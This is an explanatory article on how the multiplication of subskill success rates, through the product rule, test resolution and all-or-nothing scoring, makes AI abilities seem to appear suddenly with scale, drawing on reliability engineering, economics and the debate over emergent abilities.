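# Why AI abilities can appear suddenly when a task needs several skills at once

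## The product rule and the puzzle of sudden abilities

The product rule predicts that the chance of completing a task with several necessary parts equals the chances of completing each part, multiplied together. Researchers have used it to explain why some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems seem to appear suddenly as the systems grow. Suppose a task needs five abilities. If each ability works half the time, the whole task succeeds only 3% of the time. At 70% each, it succeeds 17% of the time, and at 90% each, 59%. The first 20-point improvement in each ability adds 14 points to the success rate of the whole task, and the second adds 42. Someone who tested only the whole task could easily conclude that the system learned it near the end, even though the individual abilities had been improving steadily.

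Each of the five abilities is a subskill, and a task that succeeds only if all its required subskills succeed is a composite task. For n subskills with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the rule is:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The product rule is exact if the subskills are independent, meaning that success at some of them doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Take an arithmetic word problem, where a system has to read the question correctly, choose the right operation and calculate correctly. If long, confusing questions cause errors in both reading and calculation, those two subskills are linked, and multiplying their separate rates gives the wrong answer. A more general formula always holds. It multiplies the chance of succeeding at the first subskill by the chance of succeeding at each later one given success at all those before it. But measuring those conditional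 rates takes about as much work as measuring the whole task. Independence is useful because it lets someone forecast performance on the whole task from separate tests of its parts.

Most of the evidence comes from language models and diffusion models. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can turn pure noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a request. Researchers have found the product rule in both. In an artificial image-making task, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found that a seemingly sudden ability to combine concepts came from steady progress on each concept, with the effects multiplying.

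### Smooth loss, jumpy abilities

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The training loss measures how badly it predicts. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Loss depends on scale, meaning the model's size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers count computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

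A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from scale, and by 2022 such formulas had a good record. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted that the scaling curves for loss spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at most other things, but CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes performance on individual tasks as choppier than the loss.

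Sudden jumps in ability show up in capability curves, which plot the success rate on a task against scale or training time. Much of the early evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. On most tasks, performance improved smoothly and predictably as models got larger, but on others the success rate stayed near zero and then jumped.

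Arithmetic became the standard example. One BIG-bench test mixed addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the version with 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's at about 10²³ FLOPs, with 68 billion. Similar jumps appeared at around the same scale in unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary of the same work, shows that models' ability to predict text follows a smooth trend, while GPT-3's score on multi-digit addition stays flat from 100 million parameters until it jumps at 13 billion.

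Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Taken literally, that covers anything that improves with size, and CSET points out that the definition leaves out the suddenness its creators clearly had in mind. Here, an emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with a sharp rise between.

These jumps were hard to predict. On a test called Word in Context, which checks whether a model understands a word's meaning in a sentence, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed. Abilities also did not appear at a fixed model size. A PaLM with 62 billion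 parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because it had better training data.

Where might the product rule come in? Wei and colleagues found one clue when they measured loss on six of the BIG-bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat and close to random, so something was getting better out of sight of the score. They suggested that a test that demands a long answer with every character right could disguise many small improvements as one jump, though they thought this an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. (How much of the suddenness comes from the scoring is still in dispute: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities and the case against them side by side.)

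Wei and colleagues also list arithmetic results that hint at the product rule. GPT-3 managed three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion, after about 13 times as much training computation. The product rule predicts that longer sums will arrive later, because they have more digits and carries to get right. This is weak evidence, since GPT-3 came in no size between those two and the real gap could be much smaller. For a cleaner test, they proposed that future work build an artificial task out of several sub-tasks, then track how each one improves with scale and what happens when they combine.

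### Missiles and O-rings

Engineers had met the same arithmetic decades earlier, while building missiles. Lusser's law, named after the German engineer Robert Lusser, applies to parts in series, meaning that the machine works only when every part works. If the parts fail independently, the machine's reliability is the product of theirs. Sources disagree about the law's origin. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that the first ten German V-1 missiles, developed under Wernher von Braun, all failed despite high-quality parts, and that Lusser, brought in as a consultant, quickly derived the law. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, instead describes the V-1 as the rival of von Braun's V-2, writes that Lusser demonstrated the law after the war in Huntsville, Alabama, and mentions a later view that it rests on earlier work by Erich Pieruschka.

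Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works only 60% of the time. With 300 such components, it works 5% of the time. For no more than one 50-component missile in 20 to fail, each component must be 99.9% reliable. Under the product rule, a chain of 50 equally good links is much weaker than any one of them, so Carhart's comparison of the missile to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link understates the problem.

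Multiplying many rates also magnifies any error in them. If the 300 components are really 99.9% reliable rather than 99%, the missile's chance of working is 74%, not 5%. According to Jones, Lusser's reliability calculations led him to announce that the Apollo program's plans to reach the Moon would fail, but overly cautious failure rates for components had made the chance of success look far too small. Multiplying estimated success rates for an AI system's subskills carries the same risk.

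Economics has its own version, from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one kind of part among thousands. In the model, a firm's product takes n tasks, and each worker has a skill q between 0 and 1, the fraction of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after that worker's task. Expected output is:

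$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\,(q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n)\,nB$$

Here k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone works perfectly. The middle of the formula is the product rule. Because the skills multiply, small differences in skill become large differences in output and wages. Kremer offered this as part of the reason rich countries are so much richer than poor ones. In the model, two mediocre workers also can't replace one good one. Whether several poor attempts by an AI system can similarly replace one good attempt depends on what its success rate means.

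### What "80% of the time" can mean

Kremer noticed that the same value for skill can describe different kinds of workers. A q of 0.95 might mean that a worker performs the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or that the worker always preserves exactly 95% of the product's value. The difference doesn't matter in Kremer's model, because firms care only about average output and workers make mistakes independently, but it does matter when testing AI systems.

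Suppose that a language model "has a subskill 80% of the time". This might mean that it succeeds on 80% of its attempts at the same question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Or it might mean that the model always gets the same 80% of questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Both models would score 80% on a test.

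Real systems mix the two. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the task length at which an AI agent's predicted success rate drops to 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code, over many steps.) For OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, this length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

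The 80% could also refer to training runs rather than test questions, meaning that 80% of runs had produced the subskill by a given time. Training starts from random parameters, and developers can repeat it with a different random start, or seed, while keeping everything else the same. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such runs for small language models called Pythia, at five sizes with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The task is itself a small composite, since the model needs two attention patterns (rules for which earlier tokens it draws on), one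 for the previous token and one for copying.

These distinctions matter a great deal for retries. If a model has a chance p of solving an item on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in K attempts, or pass@K, is:

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

When p is 80%, the chance of at least one success is 96% in two independent attempts and 99.2% in three. But a model that always solves four items in five and never solves the fifth stays at 80% however often it tries. If the 80% is the share of training runs that succeed, a model from a run that failed may need more training or a new run. Engineers face the same issue with backup parts. Carhart calculated that adding a second guidance system to a missile raises its guidance reliability from 75% to 94%, which is right only if the second system doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

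Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula on 128 math problems that Pythia models had attempted many times. It held for each problem, as the chance that the problem was still unsolved fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all the problems improved far more slowly, because a few had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved even after a great many attempts. Putting the average success rate into the formula would therefore make retries look much more useful than they are.

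Averages can cause the opposite error, making the product rule's prediction too low. In the earlier task with five subskills that each work half the time, the rule predicts 3% success. Suppose each subskill works 90% of the time on the easy half of the items and 10% of the time on the hard half, which averages to 50%. The subskills are still independent on every item, but the model completes 59% of the easy items and almost none of the hard ones. That makes about 30% overall, roughly ten times the prediction. The rule holds for each item but fails when applied to averages across items, which most tests report.

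An average across training runs may not describe any actual model. If a task needs five subskills, and each appears independently in 80% of runs, then 33% of runs will have all five. The result is some models that can do the task and about twice as many that can't, rather than models that each do it a third of the time. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of split in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They partly reset a small language model 80 times, with different seeds, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Doing well on MMLU takes both knowledge and the ability to answer in the right format. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, one group of models scored near zero because they hadn't learned the format, and another scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. In a separate experiment on adding long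 numbers, they trained models from hundreds of seeds at a range of sizes. The average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common result jumped from low to high.

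## How the number of subskills delays and steepens the curve

When all n subskills have the same success rate p, the product rule becomes:

$$P = p^n$$

This formula fixes how P depends on p. It doesn't fix the shape of a capability curve, because the horizontal axis of a capability curve is usually scale or training time. How p changes along that axis turns out to matter as much as n does. (Figures without a named source are worked out here, directly from the formulas.)

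Taking logarithms gives ln P = n ln p, so a 1% relative gain in p produces a relative gain of about n% in P. For larger gains, multiplying p by some factor multiplies P by that factor to the nth power. With five subskills, doubling p from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies P by 2⁵, or 32, raising success on the composite task from about 1% to 33%.

Late gains in p raise P more than early ones, and the difference widens as n grows. With ten subskills, raising p from 50% to 51% adds 0.02 percentage points to P, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds almost 10. If the subskills differ, improving the weakest one raises P the most. A task with four subskills at 90% and one at 30% succeeds 20% of the time. Raising the weak subskill by ten points increases that to 26%, while raising one of the strong ones by ten points increases it only to 22%.

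The midpoint of a curve is the point on the horizontal axis where success reaches 50%. Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives a midpoint of p = 0.5^(1/n), which is 0.50 for one subskill, 0.87 for five, 0.93 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The transition width is the distance over which success rises from 10% to 90%. For the same numbers of subskills, it falls from 0.80 to 0.35, 0.20 and 0.02. Plotted against p, the curve therefore moves to the right and becomes far steeper as subskills are added. On other horizontal axes, it still moves to the right but often doesn't become steeper.

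### What a test can see

A test's resolution is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero. If that is 1%, the measured score on a task with ten subskills stays at zero until p, the success rate on each subskill, passes 0.63. With a hundred subskills, it stays at zero until p passes 0.95. Every subskill can therefore work most of the time before the test detects any success on the whole task.

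The smallest success rate a test can detect depends mostly on its number of questions. A model with a true success rate of 1% will get every question wrong on 37% of 100-question tests. A test needs 299 questions to have a 95% chance of showing at least one success from that model. For a task with ten subskills that each work half the time, it needs about 3,070. Small gains are harder to detect on multiple-choice tests because lucky guesses hide them. With four options and 100 questions, a guessing model's score typically varies by about 4 points either way.

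Researchers sometimes require an even higher score before they count a result. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits curves to language models' scores on 12 benchmarks (standard tests). The fit for its main formula excludes any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those low scores were too noisy. This cutoff is sensible for curve fitting, but it would hide progress on a ten-subskill task until each subskill reached 74%.

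Improving a test's resolution from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many questions, but it only lowers the point at which success on a ten-subskill task becomes visible from p = 0.63 to p = 0.50. Testing the subskills separately would show progress much earlier.

### Putting scale on the axis

A common guess for how a subskill improves is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is the same above and below its middle. Let N be scale and c the scale at which the subskill works half the time. On a logarithmic axis, with x = ln(N/c), the curve is:

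$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the same as assuming that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are proportional to scale, so that doubling the scale doubles the odds. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and solving for x gives the midpoint:

$$x = -\ln\left(2^{1/n} - 1\right) \approx \ln n + 0.37$$

The approximation is good for large n. Each unit on this axis is a factor of e, about 2.7, so a shift of ln n means the composite task needs roughly n times the scale. The exact multiples are somewhat higher, at 14 for ten subskills and 144 for a hundred.

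The steepening is modest by comparison. The transition width is 4.39 for one subskill, 3.31 for five, 3.20 for ten and 3.10 for a hundred, and it never falls below 3.08. That means going from 10% to 90% success takes an 81-fold increase in scale with one subskill, a 24-fold increase with ten, and at least about a 22-fold increase however many subskills the task needs. Five subskills already produce more than four-fifths of the maximum possible steepening.

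Transition width doesn't measure how much warning a test gives before an ability appears. With a resolution of 1%, a single subskill is visible for a 99-fold increase in scale before it reaches its midpoint. For ten subskills the warning shrinks to an 8-fold increase, and for a hundred to about 7-fold. A finer test again adds little for a composite task, because the bottom end of its curve falls so quickly toward zero. At a resolution of 0.1%, the warning grows to 999-fold for a single subskill but only to 14-fold for ten. Much of the apparent suddenness of a composite task probably comes from this lopsided shape, more than from a steep middle.

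Psychologists use the same formula for exams in item response theory, which models how a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on their ability. Fumiko Samejima proposed a logistic curve raised to a power, which can represent the number of steps that must all go right. Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested this curve in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, using data from 648 people who took an information technology certification exam. The computer showed the answer options one at a time in random order, and the person had to accept or reject each one without making a mistake to get the question right. The exam was a natural experiment on the number of steps, because the random order meant that the same question took more correct decisions for some people than for others.

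For questions with a single right answer, the success rate fell from 64% on those that required one decision to 31% on those that required four. With more decisions, the fitted curves moved to the right and became steeper, as the formula predicts. After adjusting for the number of parameters, a model in which only the power changed with the number of decisions fit the answers better than one with a separate difficulty and steepness for each number of decisions.

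Going from one decision to four roughly tripled the average power, from 0.62 to 1.82, whereas four equal and independent steps would have quadrupled it. Bolt and colleagues point out that some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the steps were unlikely to be equally hard.

### A curve that never steepens

The logistic curve is only a guess, and another reasonable guess removes the steepening altogether. Suppose that each subskill follows:

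$$p = e^{-(c/N)^a}$$

Here a controls how quickly the subskill improves with scale. This curve is also S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, with a sharper start and a slower finish. Raising it to the power n gives:

$$P = e^{-n(c/N)^a} = e^{-\left(n^{1/a}c\,/\,N\right)^a}$$

The right-hand side is the original curve with c replaced by a larger number. So a task with ten subskills has the same curve as a task with one, moved to the right by a factor of 10^(1/a). You couldn't tell from the shape of the curve alone how many subskills a task needs.

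Krajewski and colleagues trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that a formula of this kind, with training computation in place of N, described the models' benchmark accuracy well. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. When they fitted the formula to smaller training runs, it predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation to within about 2 percentage points on average.

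They also fitted a version with separate terms for model size and training data. The exponent on model size ranged from 0.34 on a set of factual questions to 0.82 on grade-school math problems. If ten independent subskills each improved at the faster rate, and data were no constraint, the composite task would need a model about 17 times as large as a single subskill does, or about 940 times as large at the slower rate. Neither rise would be sudden, since going from 10% to 90% success would take a 43-fold increase in model size at the faster rate and nearly a 10,000-fold increase at the slower one. These increases would be the same whether the task needed one subskill or ten.

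This doesn't rule out steepening on composite tasks. A benchmark score is an average over many questions of different difficulty, so a good fit to the average doesn't show that any single subskill follows the same curve. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why their formula works, and they warn that composite tasks can look like steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a similar formula, with two parameters, as fitting accuracy once a task is above chance, which leaves out the long flat stretch that makes up most of a composite task's curve.

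Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic about finding any one curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes as training loss falls. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the setup could change the trend completely. The calculations here all assume one form for every subskill, so they are best read as illustrations.

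A bell curve gives a third answer. Suppose each subskill has a threshold, the point on the logarithmic axis at which the model acquires it, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution. Then p is the fraction of thresholds that the model has passed. Measured in standard deviations of the thresholds, the transition width is 2.56 for one subskill, 1.49 for ten and about 1.1 for a hundred. This time the width has no floor, so the curve can become arbitrarily steep with enough subskills, but halving the width for ten subskills requires roughly 10,000.

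### Waiting for the last subskill

The best-known argument for sharpening uses training time instead of scale. Alongside its experiment with image-making models, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* presents a toy model of how subskills accumulate. At every training step, each subskill that the system still lacks has the same small chance q of being learned. The subskills don't affect one another, and the system never forgets one. (The paper writes p for this chance. The letter q avoids confusion with the success rate.)

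The chance of still lacking a given subskill after t steps is (1 − q)^t, so the chance of having all n is:

$$P = \left(1 - (1-q)^t\right)^n$$

Solving for t gives the step at which P reaches any chosen level:

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1 - P^{1/n}\right)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The paper rounds this up to a whole step and notes that the delay grows only logarithmically with n. With q = 0.01, the midpoint is near step 69 for one subskill, step 269 for ten and step 495 for a hundred. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 229 steps, so very complex tasks don't take vastly longer than fairly complex ones.

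Measured in training steps, learning becomes more gradual when the task combines more subskills, although the paper describes it as "much sharper." The transition width grows from 219 steps for one subskill to 296 for ten and 306 for a hundred. The curve's maximum slope also falls. With one subskill, P rises fastest at the very start, by 1 percentage point per step. With ten subskills it never rises by more than 0.39 points per step, and with a hundred by no more than 0.37.

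Tasks that need more subskills have a longer flat start. The chance of having every subskill stays below 1% until about step 100 for ten subskills and about step 310 for a hundred. After that wait, the 306-step rise for a hundred subskills looks abrupt, particularly on a logarithmic time axis. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in training time for one subskill, 2.9-fold for ten and 1.8-fold for a hundred. The claim that more subskills make learning sharper is therefore right on a logarithmic axis or relative to the delay, but wrong when the rise is measured in steps.

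In the toy model, a system either has a subskill or lacks it, so P is the share of training runs that have acquired all n subskills by step t. Within a single run, the composite ability goes from absent to present in one step, even if n is 1. The transition width measures how much the timing of that jump varies between runs, not how long the jump takes.

The date is when the last subskill arrives, which explains why the delay keeps growing while the spread levels off. When a run still lacks 100 subskills, it picks up the next one within a step or two on average, since any of the 100 will do. When it lacks ten, the next takes about 10 steps, and when it lacks only one, that one takes about 100. Adding subskills to a task therefore adds mostly short waits at the beginning, which delay the finish a little, by an amount that hardly varies. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the last few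 long waits, which are the same for a task with ten subskills as for one with a hundred.

Statisticians have studied this as the problem of the largest of n random waiting times. Let λ = ln(1/(1 − q)), which is close to q when q is small. For large n, the formula for P turns into:

$$P \approx e^{-n e^{-\lambda t}} = e^{-e^{-(\lambda t - \ln n)}}$$

The expression on the right is the Gumbel distribution, a standard way to describe extremes such as a river's highest level in a year. The number of subskills appears in it only as ln n, which moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. Its transition width is 3.08 divided by λ, or 307 steps when q = 0.01. The widths of 296 and 306 are approaching this upper limit.

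Cipriani and Feidt (2015), in *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables*, derived a limit on the approximation's error. For a hundred subskills and q = 0.01, the limit is about 6 percentage points anywhere on the curve. The approximation is much closer at the midpoint, which it puts at step 494.7, compared with 495.0 from the exact formula. The match never becomes perfect for a fixed q, because training steps are whole numbers and the Gumbel curve is smooth. *Cluster size distributions in particle systems with asymmetric dynamics*, a physics paper that deals with the same problem, notes that the variance of the longest wait settles at a constant if waits can take any value, but keeps oscillating slightly if they come in whole steps. With a 1% chance per step, the difference is negligible.

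### Why the axis decides

The last-arrival picture applies to scale as well as time, since a composite task becomes possible only when the subskill with the highest threshold is in place. How the curve's width changes with the number of subskills depends on the upper tail of the distribution of thresholds. *Central limit theorems for correlated variables* (2009) sets out the three standard cases. The largest value follows a Gumbel distribution if the tail falls off faster than any power law, a Fréchet distribution if it falls off as a power law, and a Weibull distribution if there is a hard upper limit.

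When P is plotted against p, the curves for different n bunch up near a hard limit, because p can't exceed 1, and this is why they steepen so sharply. The curve that never steepens on a logarithmic axis is a Fréchet distribution when plotted against N itself, where its width grows by the same factor as its delay. Taking the logarithm of N turns it into a Gumbel distribution with a constant width. When a is 1, that width is 3.08, the same minimum that the logistic curve's width approaches. The bell curve also leads to the Gumbel shape, but its tail is thin enough for the width to keep shrinking.

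| How each subskill improves | Horizontal axis | Midpoint for n = 1, 10, 100 | Transition width for n = 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any way | Subskill success rate p | 0.50, 0.93, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Logistic curve | ln(N/c) | 0, 2.63, 4.97 | 4.39, 3.20, 3.10 |
| Exponential formula with a = 1 | ln(N/c) | 0.37, 2.67, 4.97 | 3.08, 3.08, 3.08 |
| Normally distributed thresholds | Standard deviations from the average threshold | 0, 1.50, 2.46 | 2.56, 1.49, 1.08 |
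| 1% chance per step | Training steps | 69, 269, 495 | 219, 296, 306 |
| 1% chance per step | ln(training steps) | 4.23, 5.59, 6.20 | 3.08, 1.06, 0.59 |

Some writers compare sudden abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a steep curve isn't enough to justify the comparison, and that the width of the transition should also shrink toward zero as some measure of the system's size grows. If that size is the number of subskills, n, the logistic and exponential curves fail this test on a logarithmic scale axis. Normally distributed thresholds barely pass, because the width falls only as one over the square root of ln n, while physicists usually expect it to fall as a power of the system's size.

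The delay is much more robust than the steepening. Whenever p is below 1, pⁿ is smaller than p, so a composite task reaches any given success rate later than its subskills do, regardless of the axis or how the subskills improve. (If they improve at different speeds, the slowest largely determines when the task reaches that rate.) But the same subskills can produce a curve that steepens on one axis and flattens on another, so a steep curve for a whole task is weak evidence that the product rule produced it, unless someone has also measured the subskills along the same axis.

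## All-or-nothing scoring and the dispute over emergent abilities

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a program can easily check each token. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this to argue that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored answers, while the models themselves improved smoothly.

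The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of model size, N. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting a token right:

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^a \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = e^{-(c/N)^a}$$

Many tests use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If the answer has L tokens and they are independent, the product rule gives:

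$$P = p^L = e^{-L(c/N)^a}$$

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It averages about L(1 − p), so it improves linearly with p. The table shows both scores for five-token answers when each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
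|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a 50-question test graded by exact match, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second smallest would score zero about 40% of the time. A researcher could easily see zeros at those two sizes and then a jump.

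But with this formula for p, all-or-nothing scoring only delays the rise, by a factor of about 210 in model size in this example, without steepening the curve on a logarithmic axis. The rise looks sudden because the long flat start falls among the model sizes that researchers tested, where scores on a small test are indistinguishable from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues list small test sets and a shortage of large models, along with the choice of score, as causes of apparent jumps.

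### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and handwritten digits

The researchers tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which was then available in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, performance measured by exact match seemed to jump as the models got larger. The same outputs improved smoothly when measured by edit distance. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance.

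Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, with each extra digit multiplying it by about the same factor. The product rule predicts this if every digit is equally hard. The researchers compared the pattern with their formula only qualitatively, so the test was loose. They also acknowledge that tokens aren't independent and that the error rate varies from one token to the next.

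"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined a list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench that Jason Wei had labeled by hand. More than 92% of them appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model's most probable option is the right one. This is weaker evidence against the metrics if most tasks used them, because most emergent abilities would then appear under them whatever the cause. The paper also rescored some multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, using a continuous measure called the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

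The product rule applies only to exact match. Multiple-choice grade creates jumps in another way, since a tiny change in probability can switch the model's top choice from a wrong option to the right one.

The clearest demonstration used networks that recognize handwritten digits, where accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same networks, counting a success only when a network classified a whole set of images correctly, an "emergent" ability appeared. The images were independent of one another, unlike the digits of a sum, so the product rule fits this case much better than it fits arithmetic.

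### What users need from a score

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with much of this in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, but denies that all emergent abilities are therefore a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, work like the hurdle because several things must go right, and one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

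In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei makes a similar point about arithmetic. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the user.

 

For tasks that need every part, Schaeffer and colleagues explain why an ability arrives late, but the late arrival is still real. The two sides mostly disagree about whether "ability" refers to the parts or to the whole. Tokens are easy to count, but they are only a rough stand-in for subskills. Writing the third digit of a sum may use several subskills, and writing the fourth may use the same ones again.

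A more practical test of a smooth measure is whether it helps with prediction. Barak points out that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler parts before they have solved it, so forecasters may not have a smooth measure when they need one. Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores from smaller models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

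### Counting very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed the prediction problem while keeping all-or-nothing scoring. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has passed a set number of times, usually once or twice. If it takes K attempts to get r passes, the estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000. The repeated attempts measure the success rate of a single attempt, unlike retries that help a model solve a task. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would hide such small rates.

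Starting from the scaling law for loss, they derived a task scaling law with the same form as the formula for p above. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

$$P = e^{-(c/N)^a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln(-\ln P) = a\ln c - a\ln N$$

They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the smaller models in each series to predict how well the largest would perform. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the largest model in the first series. The actual rate was 5.990%.

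That was the best of four predictions. The others missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true value. The closest forecast also needed a separate curve for each problem, and it used the loss on reference solutions when a problem was too hard for the small models. A single curve for the average score missed by 9%. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so the prediction extended only a short way along the low end of the capability curve.

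Performance is harder to forecast from much smaller models. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well the largest Pythia model would do on grade-school math problems. Forecasts based on training computation became reliable only when they included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computation. A formula based on the probability that models assigned to reference solutions had much more stable parameters, which settled with models that used up to about 100,000 times less computation than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall.

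### Why multiplication can't speed up the curve

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow their law. They tested models on eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must work out an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the line that their law predicts will be straight bent downward, meaning that success improved faster and faster relative to the prediction. They called this accelerated emergence.

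Several researchers had suggested that emergent abilities come from tasks with many steps. Hu and colleagues proved that, if each step follows the task scaling law, combining steps has the opposite effect. To see why, let x = ln N, and let step i have its own constants cᵢ and aᵢ. Define its loss as:

$$k_i = -\ln P_i = (c_i/N)^{a_i}$$

Multiplying success rates means adding losses, so the quantity to plot for the whole task is F = ln(k₁ + … + kₙ). As x grows, each kᵢ changes at the rate −aᵢkᵢ. The slope of F is therefore:

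$$\frac{dF}{dx} = -\frac{a_1k_1 + \dots + a_nk_n}{k_1 + \dots + k_n} = -\sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here wᵢ is step i's share of the total loss, so the slope is minus a weighted average of the steps' speeds. Differentiating once more gives:

$$\frac{d^2F}{dx^2} = \sum_i w_i a_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i w_i a_i\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the speeds, which can't be negative. It is zero only if every step improves at the same speed, in which case the whole task follows the law exactly. Otherwise F bends upward, and progress slows relative to the law.

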